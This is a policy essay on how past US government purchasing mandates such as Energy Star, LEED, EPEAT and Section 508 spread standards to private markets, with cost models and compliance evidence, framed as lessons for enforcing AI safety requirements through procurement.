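# What past government purchasing mandates for digital standards teach about enforcing AI safety requirements

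## How government purchasing can change a whole market

A purchasing mandate limits a government body to buying products or services that meet a stated requirement. Governments adopt mandates partly to get better goods for themselves and partly to push a whole industry toward a standard without passing a law that binds it. Whether the push works depends on spillover, a change in what vendors offer or customers buy outside the sales the mandate covers.

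The US federal government buys enough that its purchasing could plausibly change a whole market. The Congressional Research Service's July 2012 report, *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, put federal contract spending at $541.1 billion in fiscal year 2010, about 4 percent of GDP. It also estimated that about 22 percent of US workers had employers subject to contracting requirements from executive orders. *The greener, the better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida 2024) gives a spending figure of $694 billion for fiscal 2022. The government's share of any particular market may still be small, though, which matters a good deal below.

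Whether purchasing mandates could also enforce AI safety requirements depends on how such mandates work in general and what they cost the firms that meet them. These requirements are duties meant to reduce severe harm from an AI system, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or submitting to an outside audit.

### Purchasing mandates and regulation

A regulation binds everyone who does what it covers. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, for instance, would have required anyone placing a "high-risk" AI system on the EU market to put it through a conformity assessment. The proposal set fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an analysis of how EU rules might spread abroad.

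A purchasing mandate binds only firms that want to sell to the government. A firm that dislikes the terms can legally stop selling to the government and keep selling the same product to everyone else.

For firms that keep selling to the government, the requirement becomes a contract term, so a breach can bring penalties. President Trump's executive order of March 26, 2026 on diversity programs at federal contractors is a typical case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026), agencies can respond to a breach by canceling or suspending the contract and considering debarment (shutting the firm out of future federal work), and the Attorney General is to consider suing under the False Claims Act, the main statute against defrauding the government. The clause also goes into subcontracts (known as flow-down),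 so it can reach firms that never deal with an agency directly. A federal judge in Maryland declined to block the order on free speech grounds, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

A president can also start a mandate without a new statute. An executive order directly instructs only government officials, but if it tells them to put a certain term in every contract, it also governs what private firms do. Krent, in *The Common Law Powers of the Presidency*, traces the practice to 1905, when Theodore Roosevelt forbade convict labor on public contracts. Modern orders mostly rest on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president issue policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing.

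Government purchasing mandates usually start with an executive order, followed by regulations and then guidance to agencies. The Eleventh Circuit's *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026) describes one example. In February 2022, President Biden ordered that construction firms on federal projects worth $35 million or more must generally sign a project labor agreement, a site-wide contract with unions signed before hiring. The council that writes federal purchasing regulations turned the order into binding rules in December 2023, after a public comment period, and the White House budget office then told agencies how to handle exceptions. Congress passed no legislation to create the requirement. Two builders' associations sued, and in April 2026 the appeals court found them unlikely to win, partly because the exceptions let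 agencies drop the requirement wherever it would conflict with the statute on open competition.

Presidents do not always win these cases. Under the traditional test, which the Congressional Research Service describes as loose, courts uphold an order if it has some reasonable connection to economy or efficiency in purchasing. Judges have since tightened the test. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against an order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit threw out a minimum wage for contractors, holding that the president may only carry out specific provisions of the 1949 act. The Tenth Circuit upheld the same minimum wage, and Krent notes that the Fifth did too, in 2025. Arnold & Porter point out that the Supreme Court has never directly ruled on how far the act reaches. An order also cannot contradict a statute, which is why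 the D.C. Circuit struck down one that penalized contractors for replacing strikers. The safest requirement is therefore one that clearly affects the cost or quality of what the government is buying.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order. George H. W. Bush prohibited agencies from requiring project labor agreements, Clinton revoked the ban, George W. Bush told agencies neither to require nor to prohibit the agreements, Obama encouraged them, and Biden made them the default. Trump's budget office kept Biden's order in force in 2025. A vendor deciding whether to redesign a product to meet a rule set this way has to guess how long the rule will last.

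Suppliers have to guess how strictly agencies will apply a purchasing mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Considerations in Federal Procurement* (January 2013) found that federal preferences for greener products were seldom absolute, even where the law said agencies were "required" to buy them. For example, an agency could skip products made from plant material if it couldn't get them competitively within a reasonable time.

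### When a vendor changes everything it sells

Take a vendor that sells one product to both government and private customers. A mandate arrives. The vendor has to decide whether to comply at all, and if it does, whether to change the product for everyone or to keep a separate government version, a product line apart for public buyers that leaves the commercial product as it was. Six quantities settle most of this:

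- *P* is the vendor's profit on government sales before the mandate, and *g* is the number of government units.
- *n* is the number of units it sells to everyone else.
- *c* is the added cost per unit of meeting the requirement, and *F* is the one-time fixed cost of complying (design work, testing, paperwork).
- *S* is the cost of keeping a separate government version.

The vendor complies at all if its profit on government sales, after the added unit cost, exceeds the fixed cost:

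*P* − *c* × *g* > *F*

It changes the whole product line if the added unit cost across its other sales comes to less than the cost of a separate version:

*c* × *n* < *S*

*F* does not affect whether the vendor sells one version or two, because a vendor that stays in the government market pays it either way. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about companies facing EU rules and describes the same two choices.

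Suppose a vendor sells 1 million units to the government, for a profit of $40 million, and 9 million units to other buyers. Complying with a government requirement has a fixed cost of $10 million, and making a separate government version would cost $25 million. If the requirement also adds $2 to the cost of each unit, the vendor keeps the government business, because the $38 million left after that added cost is far more than the $10 million fixed cost. The vendor also changes the other 9 million units, because doing so costs $18 million, which is less than the cost of a separate version. If the requirement adds $5 per unit, changing those other units would cost $45 million, so the vendor makes a separate version for the government.

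At a unit cost of $5, the vendor only breaks even. The government business brings in $40 million, and subtracting $5 million in unit costs and the $10 million fixed cost leaves $25 million, which is what the separate version costs. The decision to comply at all therefore has to include the cost of the cheaper option, whether that is one version or two. The vendor gains from complying only if *P* − *c* × *g* − *F* exceeds the smaller of *c* × *n* and *S*. The table applies this condition to four unit costs, still with invented numbers.

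| Added cost per unit | Government profit after unit and fixed costs | Cost of changing the other 9m units | Cost of a separate version | What the vendor does | Profit left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | $28m | $18m | $25m | Changes everything | $10m |
| $4 | $26m | $36m | $25m | Splits the line | $1m |
| $5 | $25m | $45m | $25m | Splits the line, or leaves | $0 |
| $6 | $24m | $54m | $25m | Leaves the government market | −$1m if it stayed |

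If meeting the standard costs less than about $2.78 a unit ($25 million divided by 9 million), the vendor sells one version to everyone, and private customers get the government's standard without asking for it. Between $2.78 and $5, the vendor makes two versions and only the government gets the standard. Above $5, the vendor stops selling to the government.

A big private market makes spillover harder, because the vendor has to pay the added cost on every private unit. With 90 million private units instead of 9 million, the vendor switches to two versions when the added cost reaches about 28 cents per unit. Doubt about the rule's future also matters, even when the rule is cheap. If the vendor expects the rule to last half as long, the relevant sales and profits halve while fixed costs stay the same, and the surplus in the $2 case falls from $10 million to zero.

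The arithmetic above also assumes that private customers don't care about the change, but they might. If the compliant product is slower or clumsier, the vendor loses private sales by extending it to everyone, which favors keeping two versions. If customers see compliance as a sign of quality, they may pay more for it. At $5 a unit, private buyers willing to pay $3 more would cut the net cost of changing everything from $45 million to $18 million, making one version the better choice again. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* adds that two versions cost more when the requirement affects the foundations of a system, since the vendor must then separate them early and duplicate more of the work. Vendors who already sell different products to different customers have less to lose from adding another.

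Once a software company has written a keyboard shortcut or a stronger encryption routine, including it in every copy often costs almost nothing, while maintaining two versions of the code is extra work. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell the same version to everyone. That changes when a vendor must repeat work for each customer, such as running separate servers or hiring staff with security clearances to manage them. Section 508, the US requirement that agencies buy technology people with disabilities can use, is the usual example of a mandate that improved products for the whole market, whereas FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, is a standard example of one that led vendors to sell separate government and commercial versions.

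### Evidence from green buildings in California

A government purchasing mandate can spread a standard even among firms that sell nothing to the government, by changing the market they buy from. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014), the most careful study of this effect, examines California cities that required their own new public buildings to be green but did not require this of private developers. Most of these policies named LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a rating scheme that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A developer registers a project, earns points for design features and gets a certificate. Architects, engineers and contractors can take an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals.

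Cities with green policies were larger, richer and better educated than cities without them, and their residents were greener to begin with, which makes the two hard to compare. Simcoe and Toffel therefore built a matched sample from data on 735 cities between 2001 and 2008. They grouped cities by population and by the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses (a stand-in for environmental taste), and removed any group that lacked either an adopting or a non-adopting city. That left 26 adopters and 180 comparison cities, and the two sets no longer differed significantly in income, education or other measures of green preference. California's four largest cities dropped out because they had no match.

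Adopting cities had 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year a policy had been in force, which the 2014 paper reports as a 30 percent increase over an average total of 7.4. The 2014 estimate is preferable to the one in an earlier version of the paper, which gave a larger effect. *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reported from that earlier version that LEED spread "nearly twice as fast" in adopting cities.

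Simcoe and Toffel also studied cities that had no policy but bordered one that did. These 80 cities had 12 percent more private registrations than a matched group of 291 other cities. This is a useful check because a city government that favors green building might also speed up permits for green private projects, but it could not do so in neighboring cities. Supplier training also increased, with the number of accredited professionals rising by 22 percent in adopting cities (an estimate significant only at the 10 percent level) and by 10 percent in neighboring ones.

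The panel analysis, which follows each city before and after its policy, gives less clear results. Private registrations rose faster after adoption, but the change was statistically significant only in the larger group of neighboring cities, not in the adopting cities. Accreditations in the neighboring cities were already rising faster than in the comparison group before the policies took effect. The paper's suggested explanation is public debate ahead of a policy. That might be right, but some of the training effect could equally have come from something else.

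Guaranteed demand from a city government can break a deadlock in which developers won't build green until there are people who know how, and professionals won't train until there is work. That would explain why private developers follow a rule that doesn't apply to them, and the two other explanations considered here don't fit the results. If the policy worked by making people aware of LEED, it should have had a bigger effect in greener cities, and it didn't. If it worked by letting existing suppliers cut their prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where competition is weak, and it wasn't.

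To test for the deadlock, Simcoe and Toffel used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. For the supply of professionals, they used green policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which would encourage architects in the region to train but should not directly affect local developers. A 2.7-fold rise in accredited professionals nearby led to about 0.56 more private registrations in a city by 2008. To measure the effect in the other direction, they used the amount of new construction as the outside factor and found that each private registration produced about three more accredited professionals. Both effects are positive, as a deadlock requires, but Simcoe and Toffel make clear that this doesn't prove one existed.

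This is at best partial evidence about software. Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending it to markets where the government's share is small, the buyer gets little direct benefit, or the standard is already mature. Construction had none of these problems. Government accounted for 26 percent of spending on maintenance and repair construction, LEED buildings rented for about 3 to 5 percent more, and LEED was just emerging as the dominant scheme.

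Buildings also differ from software because each one is a separate project, so a developer never has to choose between making one version and two. The California results therefore can't show how a software vendor would make that choice, which matters for the cost tests. But they show that a mandate can create a pool of trained people whom private customers then hire. A software standard that needs specialist testers or auditors could spread the same way.

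The nearest software evidence comes from France, which changed its purchasing policy to make agencies favor open-source software over proprietary products. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared France with the rest of the EU and found nearly 600,000 more open-source contributions a year from France. The number of French companies using open-source software rose by between 0.6 and 5.4 percent a year, which shows spillover to private buyers, though the low end of that range is slight. The policy was also easy to follow because open-source software usually costs nothing to license, so we can learn little from it about a requirement that makes a product more expensive.

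### When government demand pushes private buyers away

Government purchasing can also reduce private purchases of the compliant product. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, argued that this happens when each extra unit costs more to make than the last. The government's orders raise the price, some private customers switch to the ordinary product, and total use of the compliant product rises by less than the government buys. If production gets cheaper with scale, however, the government's orders lower the price and private customers buy more. Marron also showed that a green purchasing policy can change an industry's total output and, in some circumstances, leave the environment worse off.

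So the objection matters most when supply is slow to expand, as with a scarce material, a factory at capacity or a small number of qualified people. It is weak where producers can add output at the same or lower cost. Simcoe and Toffel take the argument seriously but found no clear example of it in green purchasing. The closest case was renewable electricity, where subsidies seemed to go into marketing the existing supply to consumers rather than building new power plants. They also worry that when a mandate has a sharp pass mark, suppliers may cluster just above it, including some who would otherwise have done better.

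Chiappinelli and colleagues tested for crowding out among publicly traded US companies between 2007 and 2019, using a federal program that favors products with recycled content and covers about a sixth of the federal purchasing budget. They compared firms before and after their first green contract with firms that had not won one. Winners' sales to private customers rose, and their emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5 percent, though total emissions showed no detectable change. This is decent evidence against the simplest form of crowding out, in which a supplier diverts its green output from private customers to the government. It doesn't settle Marron's point about prices, because the data record the winning firms' revenue, which higher prices would also raise, and don't capture private buyers who gave up and bought something else from another company.

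A software mandate is more likely to cause a shortage of people who test and certify the software than of the software itself, which is rarely scarce because vendors can supply more copies. If the mandate sends every government supplier to the same few assessors at once, private customers who want the same check will pay more or wait longer, at least until the extra work attracts new assessors, as it drew architects and contractors into LEED training in California.

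## Energy Star computers and the 1993 federal purchasing order

When Energy Star began, manufacturers tested their own machines, so the program did not rely on outside assessors, whom a software mandate might overload. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the label in June 1992 as a voluntary program for computers and monitors and added printers in January 1993, according to *Energy star computers*, a report from the Electric Power Research Institute. Companies that met the requirements could use the logo in their advertising.

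On April 21, 1993, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12845, which made the voluntary Energy Star label a requirement for federal purchases. Any microcomputers, monitors and printers that agencies bought now had to meet the Energy Star requirements, unless the agency granted an exemption.

### What the label and the order required

To earn the label, a computer or monitor had to drop to 30 watts or less after a period of inactivity, and a computer with a built-in monitor had to drop to 60 watts or less. Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012), the EPA's history of the program, puts the saving at 70 percent of normal power use. From October 1995, printers had limits of 15 to 45 watts, depending on speed. The first requirements covered only this low-power "sleep" state and did not limit power use while someone was working on the machine.

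*Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993) gave agencies 180 days to comply, until October 18. Agency heads could grant exemptions case by case if labelled equipment was unavailable, cost significantly more, or didn't suit the agency's performance needs or mission. Vendors also had to ship federal machines with the sleep feature already switched on. The EPA didn't add that condition to the label until October 1995, so for two years the federal requirement was stricter than the label it relied on.

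Enforcement was weak because the order set no penalty for agencies that violated it. Agencies had to report their exemptions each year to the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, but a buyer who ignored the order and never asked for an exemption had nothing to report. The order also gave outsiders no right to enforce it, so a vendor that lost a sale to a rival whose computers lacked the Energy Star label couldn't sue on that basis.

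### Why manufacturers could comply cheaply

The best contemporary study is *Efficiency Improvements in U.S. Office Equipment* (Koomey, Cramer and colleagues, 1995), from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a Department of Energy research center. It reported that manufacturers expected to add the sleep feature to computers and monitors at negligible cost. Companies have reasons to misstate such estimates, but among 70 color monitors in a 1994 magazine review, models with power management cost no more than models without it.

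Laptop makers were already starting to add power-saving features because their machines ran on batteries. Desktop makers could have done the same, but Energy Star reports that by 1992 they blamed a lack of demand more than technical problems for not doing so. One large manufacturer had considered adding low-power states to its main product line, until the marketing department told the developers not to bother.

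Energy Star computers are an easy case for the cost test from the previous section, because the added cost per unit was close to zero and a separate government version would have required manufacturers to design and stock a second set of models.

Koomey and colleagues noted that some early Energy Star machines interfered with office networks and that others took more than a second or two to wake up. Users could avoid both problems by turning off the power-saving feature.

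### How fast labelled machines spread

Clinton's order described the federal government as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment, but the government's share of the US market was modest. Agencies bought about half a million microcomputers a year, or 5 to 10 percent of all US computer sales, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, another Electric Power Research Institute report. Harris and Johnson, in *Potential Energy, Cost, and CO2 Savings from Energy-Efficient Government Purchasing*, later put the federal share of office equipment at 3 to 5 percent. They estimated that all levels of government together bought at least 10 percent of energy-using products, a figure that some later reports wrongly give for the federal government alone.

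Labelled products spread well beyond that share. By the end of 1994 buyers could choose from more than 2,000 labelled models, and every major manufacturer had joined the program. Koomey and colleagues estimated the labelled share of US sales for each type of equipment:

| Year | PCs and monitors | Laser printers | Fax machines (outside the order) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 15% | 10% | 0% |
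| 1994 | 26% | 50% | 0% |
| 1995 | 38% | 90% | 10% |
| 1996 (projected) | 49% | 100% | 50% |
| 1997 (projected) | 61% | 100% | 100% |

If the 1995 figure for PCs is right, there was clear spillover, because most of the labelled machines went to private customers. Even if the federal share was the full 10 percent and every federal purchase complied, other buyers took the remaining 28 points, or about three-quarters of all labelled PCs.

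The PC figures may be unreliable, though, because they rise by 11 or 12 points every year until 2000, which looks more like a line drawn between two guesses than a count of sales. The printer figures are estimates too, but the gap between printers and PCs is so wide that it is probably real.

### How much of this the order caused

Koomey and colleagues called the order a major reason for the rapid adoption of Energy Star equipment, and the EPA's history credits it with a significant increase in supply. Neither compared the US market with a similar market that had no such order. The EPA was also judging its own program, and the Department of Energy, which helps agencies buy efficient products, paid for Koomey's Berkeley study.

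Some of the change would have happened without the order. The EPA had worked out the sleep requirement with manufacturers in 1992, and the first labelled products reached the market in June 1993, two months after Clinton signed the order. Companies had almost certainly started designing those products before they knew the government would require them.

Differences between products also suggest that the order only partly explains the label's spread. It covered both PCs and laser printers, yet by 1995 labelled models made up an estimated 90 percent of printer sales and only 38 percent of PC sales. The order didn't cover fax machines, but Koomey and colleagues expected every new one to qualify within about two years of joining the program. That forecast can't show what would have happened to PCs without the order, but it does show that the researchers thought the label could spread quickly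 without a mandate when compliance was cheap.

The order most likely sped up a change that manufacturers could already make, because it let product developers answer their marketing departments' objection that nobody would buy the feature. How much time this saved is unknown.

The same thing seems to have happened under George W. Bush, who ordered agencies to buy devices that use little power on standby, generally one watt or less. In *Mission, Money, and Process Makeover*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank otherwise skeptical of green purchasing, credits that order with making low standby power normal in office electronics. It also says that many state and local governments copied the federal requirement to buy Energy Star products.

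### Sleep features that nobody used

A labelled computer saves energy only if its sleep feature is on, and in the mid-1990s it usually wasn't. Koomey and colleagues estimated that about 10 percent of labelled PCs and monitors had the feature enabled. *Measured energy savings and performance of power-managed personal computers and monitors*, also from Berkeley, describes an audit of several dozen Energy Star machines in which 11 percent of PCs had the feature fully enabled. About two-thirds of the monitors did, because they were easier to configure and less likely to interfere with the rest of the system.

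The program's benefits depended heavily on whether users had the power-saving feature on. Koomey and colleagues projected savings of about 10 terawatt-hours a year by 2010 if users' habits stayed the same. Their most likely case was 17 terawatt-hours, which assumed that half of labelled PCs and 70 percent of labelled monitors would have the feature on. They also considered whether people who owned an "efficient" computer might stop switching it off at night, which would reduce the savings.

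Changing the factory setting in 1995 didn't fully solve the problem. The purchasing mandate changed the computers vendors built much more easily than it changed how people used them. Energy Star reported around 2012 that about 95 percent of office monitors had power management enabled but only 25 percent of office desktops did, even though Microsoft had fixed many of the technical obstacles in Windows. Bush had also ordered federal agencies in 2007 to use power management on their own machines.

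### Agencies that ignored their own rule

Later presidents and Congress extended the purchasing requirement to many other products. Clinton issued a broader order in 1999, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Agencies had to buy products that carried the Energy Star label or met efficiency levels set by the Federal Energy Management Program, a Department of Energy office. An agency head could grant written exceptions, for example when an efficient product would not pay for itself, and combat-related purchases were exempt.

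In the summer of 2007 the Alliance to Save Energy, an advocacy group, checked whether agencies were complying. It searched the federal website that lists solicitations (invitations to bid) worth more than $25,000 and found 164 that included a covered product. *A Review of Federal Agency Compliance with Energy-Efficient Procurement Laws* (Capanna, Devranoglu and Loper, 2008) counted a solicitation as compliant if it specified the efficiency level, cited the relevant law or regulation, or required labelled products. Only 12 of the 164 (7 percent) met any of these criteria. Another eight mentioned efficiency vaguely, and counting them raises the figure to 12 percent.

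The Alliance also called 25 purchasing officials. Two knew the requirement in detail and thought it was partly their job to apply it, while 16 knew little or nothing about it. Purchasing staff said they generally bought what the requesting employee asked for, and the engineers who wrote the specifications often trusted purchasing staff to catch any legal requirements. Government shopping sites made compliance harder. GSA's site had no compliant model in 41 of 63 covered categories, and the Defense Logistics Agency's site had none in 59 of 74. Both agencies argued that their job was to supply what their customers wanted.

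Officials also blamed the lack of a standard contract clause, and the councils that write federal purchasing regulations added one in December 2007. When the Alliance repeated its review in 2010, the compliance rate had risen from 12 to 46 percent. The clause probably explains much of the rise, since any reference to the policy was enough to count as compliance.

Scodel and DeMates (2015), in *From Policy to Compliance*, used a better method. They reviewed 765 solicitations from fiscal 2015 and assessed separately whether each met the legal minimum, by including the clause or a compliant efficiency level, and whether it was likely to result in an efficient purchase. About 49 percent met the legal minimum. In solicitations for specific products, only 39 percent of the products had a proper efficiency requirement, and for computers and electronics only 36 percent did. Chalasani, Johnson and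 colleagues (2020), in *Messaging for Impact*, reported that the share of solicitations meeting the legal minimum had reached 57 percent by fiscal 2018, after the Department of Energy increased its training and outreach.

These studies measure what agencies asked for, so they don't show exactly what agencies bought. A vendor might supply a labelled computer without anyone asking, especially once most computers had the label. The studies also leave out small purchases. *The Path to Savings* (Taylor and Fujita, 2012) found that government purchase cards, which work like company credit cards, accounted for more than 80 percent of federal purchasing transactions but only about $20 billion in spending.

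ITIF concludes from the Berkeley data that green purchasing has a poor record, with agencies meeting the legal minimum only about 55 percent of the time. It blames tight budgets, a habit of choosing the lowest price, and the lack of penalties. It also argues that agencies put their missions first, and the differences between offices support this. Scodel and DeMates found that the Navy's facilities command, which manages buildings, complied in 94 percent of its solicitations, while the command that buys ships complied in 29 percent.

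Timing may partly explain how a rule that agencies so often ignored could have changed the computer market. All of these studies come at least 14 years after Clinton's order, and agencies may have followed it more closely in 1993, when it was new and covered only a few products. Vendors also had to decide what to build before they knew how strictly agencies would follow it. When compliance costs almost nothing, even a moderate chance of losing federal sales is enough to justify it.

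### The gas-powered alarm clock

Researchers worried from the start about self-certification, in which vendors vouch for their own products with no outside check beforehand. Koomey and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that nobody had independently verified the data in the EPA's list of qualifying products.

Fifteen years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, showed how little protection the system offered. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products with invented energy savings. The program certified 15 of them, rejected two and never answered on the other three. Officials asked no questions before approving a gasoline-powered alarm clock and a "room air cleaner." Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010) reported that the air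 cleaner's picture seemed to show a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reported that real companies tried to buy two of the fake products because the fake firms appeared on the program's list of partners.

The test showed how easily a dishonest company could get the label. It didn't measure how many real products fell short, and a major computer maker had a reputation to protect, so it had much more to lose from cheating than a fake firm did. Still, federal buyers who relied on the label were trusting the vendor's word that a product met the standard.

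The EPA responded by moving to third-party assessment. From 2011, manufacturers had to have an EPA-recognized laboratory test each product and an independent certification body review the results before they could use the label. Energy Star's later terms for computer makers also require them to take part in continuing verification tests and to let the government test products bought on the open market. A product that exists only on paper, such as a fictitious alarm clock, can't pass a laboratory test. The new checks added a cost for manufacturers that the original program had avoided, although a company can spread the cost of testing one model over every unit it sells.

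### Apple's week outside the EPEAT register

EPEAT, the Electronic Product Environmental Assessment Tool, is a register of greener electronics whose criteria cover power use, toxic materials, packaging and how easily a recycler can take a product apart. In 2007 Bush ordered agencies to meet at least 95 percent of their needs for covered electronics with EPEAT products. EPA's *Evaluation of the Environmentally Preferable Purchasing Program* (2013) recorded federal purchases of about 972,000 registered products in 2008 and 2.9 million in 2009. It had no data on purchases of unregistered computers, so nobody could tell whether agencies were meeting the 95 percent target.

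In June 2012 Apple asked EPEAT to remove its 39 registered computers and monitors, saying its design direction no longer fit the register's requirements. Apple had just released a thin MacBook Pro with a battery glued to its case, which repair specialists said would be hard to recycle. After the news became public in early July, San Francisco, whose own policy required EPEAT computers, announced that city agencies would stop buying Macs. On July 13 Bob Mansfield, Apple's head of hardware engineering, published a letter calling the withdrawal a mistake and saying that all eligible products were back on the register.

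Public buyers clearly had some leverage over Apple, even though it earned most of its money from consumers, because they could easily switch to other brands. Returning also cost Apple little, since its older products already qualified. But Mansfield's letter referred to complaints from loyal customers, and bad publicity among ordinary buyers may have worried Apple more than lost government sales. The timing alone doesn't show which mattered more.

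Apple also rejoined EPEAT without redesigning anything. It registered the new MacBook Pro too, and in October EPEAT decided that this and other ultra-thin laptops met its disassembly criteria. The buyers got Apple to rejoin, but EPEAT then accepted the product that had caused the dispute. A powerful vendor may find it easier to influence how a standard is interpreted than to leave it.

### The label's position in 2026

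According to the Federal Energy Management Program (2024), a federal statute now requires agencies to buy products that the EPA certifies or the program designates. This is a firmer legal basis than Clinton's order, because a president can't revoke a statute the way Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's broader order on federal sustainability in January 2025. The 2005 act also established the Energy Star program in law.

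The label is less secure politically. News organizations reported in May 2025 that EPA leaders had told staff they planned to end the program, and the administration's budget proposed eliminating the office that ran it. Congress continued to fund Energy Star in the spending law it passed in January 2026. Agencies still can't follow the purchasing mandate unless the EPA updates the specifications and maintains the list of certified products.

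## Accessible technology under Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal technology to be accessible, lets any disabled person file a complaint against an agency that violates it, whereas outsiders had no way to enforce the Energy Star order.

The first version of Section 508, from 1986, required officials to write accessibility guidelines for electronic office equipment and agencies to follow them, but it set no penalty and gave nobody a way to complain. Congress rewrote the section in 1998. The new version applies to technology that agencies develop, buy, maintain or use, and it requires them to give disabled employees and disabled members of the public access comparable to what everyone else gets. Congress also told the U.S. Access Board, a small federal agency that specializes in accessibility, to write technical standards, which became part of the federal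 purchasing regulations.

### From a federal checklist to an international standard

The Access Board published its standards in December 2000, and the right to complain took effect six months later. The standards covered software, websites, phones, video and office equipment. Software, for example, had to work from the keyboard and give a screen reader (a program that reads the display aloud) enough information for a blind person to use the software. Websites had to follow 16 rules, such as giving every image a text description.

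The list became outdated. DeLancey (2015) pointed out in *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* that accessibility standards were changing faster than federal law. No item on the list clearly covered PDFs, although many library databases delivered their articles in that format.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a newer alternative in 2008, version 2.0 of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Its 12 guidelines are divided into testable criteria at levels A, AA and AAA. In January 2017 the Access Board replaced its own web rules with the A and AA criteria, extended them to software and electronic documents, and gave agencies a year to prepare. Vendors could now build to the same guidelines for federal buyers and customers abroad. But Section 508 stayed with version 2.0 when the Consortium published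 2.1 in 2018.

### Who can complain, and what they can win

A disabled employee or member of the public files a Section 508 complaint with the agency itself, which handles it under the procedure it uses for disability discrimination in its own programs. In *Orozco v. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that someone who has filed a complaint can also sue.

Someone who wins a Section 508 complaint can expect an order to fix the problem and perhaps attorney's fees. Damages are unlikely, because Section 508 borrows its remedies from a neighboring section of the act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that Congress hadn't allowed damages against federal agencies under that section. The complaint is against the agency, so a blind employee who can't use a program has no claim under Section 508 against the company that sold it.

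Agencies receive few Section 508 complaints. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, the latest of the yearly assessments that Congress now requires, found that 15 of 60 agencies had received complaints in the past year. They received 136 in total, 81 of them at one agency, and had resolved 125.

### One purchase, step by step

When an agency needs software for booking appointments, its purchasing team starts with market research, which should include finding out which products are accessible. The team's main evidence is the vendor's accessibility conformance report. Vendors usually write this report by filling in the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a free form from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. For each requirement on the form, the vendor enters "supports," "partially supports," "does not support" or "not applicable" and adds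 comments.

Vendors certify their own products on the VPAT, but unusually for self-certification, they can use the form to admit faults. According to ITI guidance quoted by the consultancy ADA Compliance Pros, ITI doesn't review completed forms, no VPAT certification exists, and the form has no pass mark. The buyer has to decide how many "partially supports" entries are too many.

The agency then writes accessibility requirements into the solicitation, compares the bids, signs a contract that should include an accessibility clause, and checks what the vendor delivers. GSA asked agencies how often they take each step, defining "almost always" as at least 90 percent of the time and "rarely or never" as 10 percent or less.

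| Step | Almost always | Rarely or never |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consider accessibility in market research | 38% | 20% |
| Put all the requirements in the solicitation | 48% | 15% |
| Consider accessibility when evaluating bids | 42% | 25% |
| Put a compliance clause in the contract | 38% | 28% |
| Check the delivered product | 30% | 27% |
| Raise faults with the vendor | 45% | 20% |

Agencies may buy an inaccessible product if compliance would impose an undue burden, which the U.S. Code requires them to explain in writing, or would fundamentally alter the product. National security systems are exempt. The exception agencies use most is "best meets," which lets an agency buy the product that comes closest when none on the market satisfies every requirement. Eight agencies reported 979 "best meets" exceptions in force, compared with 45 for undue burden and 34 for fundamental alteration. These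 are minimums, because about half of agencies don't track exceptions. An agency that uses an exception should still offer disabled users another way to get the information or service, but about two-thirds of agencies don't write plans for this.

If the vendor's report is wrong, the agency has to discover that for itself. It can then reject the product, demand a fix or count the fault against the vendor in future bids. In its latest recommendations, GSA urges agencies to do all of these things and to make vendors pay for the repairs, which suggests that many agencies don't. A losing bidder could also protest the award, and a vendor that knowingly lied would risk a case under the False Claims Act. If anyone notices that an honest vendor's report was too optimistic, the most likely consequence is a request to fix the product.

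### The claim that purchasing changed the market

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government contracts law at George Washington University, argues that Section 508 reshaped the commercial market without regulating it. In Tillipman's account, other large buyers began demanding the same documentation, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Tillipman treats Section 508 as a template for making AI testing a condition of federal purchases.

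The argument is plausible, but Tillipman offers no data for it. The evidence is good for the documentation and much weaker for the products.

DeLancey, a librarian at Western Kentucky University, began collecting VPATs from the library's database vendors in 2013. Only one of 17 vendors had published its form, and one took nine months to supply it. *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates* (Tucker, Rall and Ireton, 2026) covers 15 academic publishers and content providers, all of which had a VPAT, with 13 freely available online. Both samples are small and the vendors differ, but the change is too big to be due to sampling.

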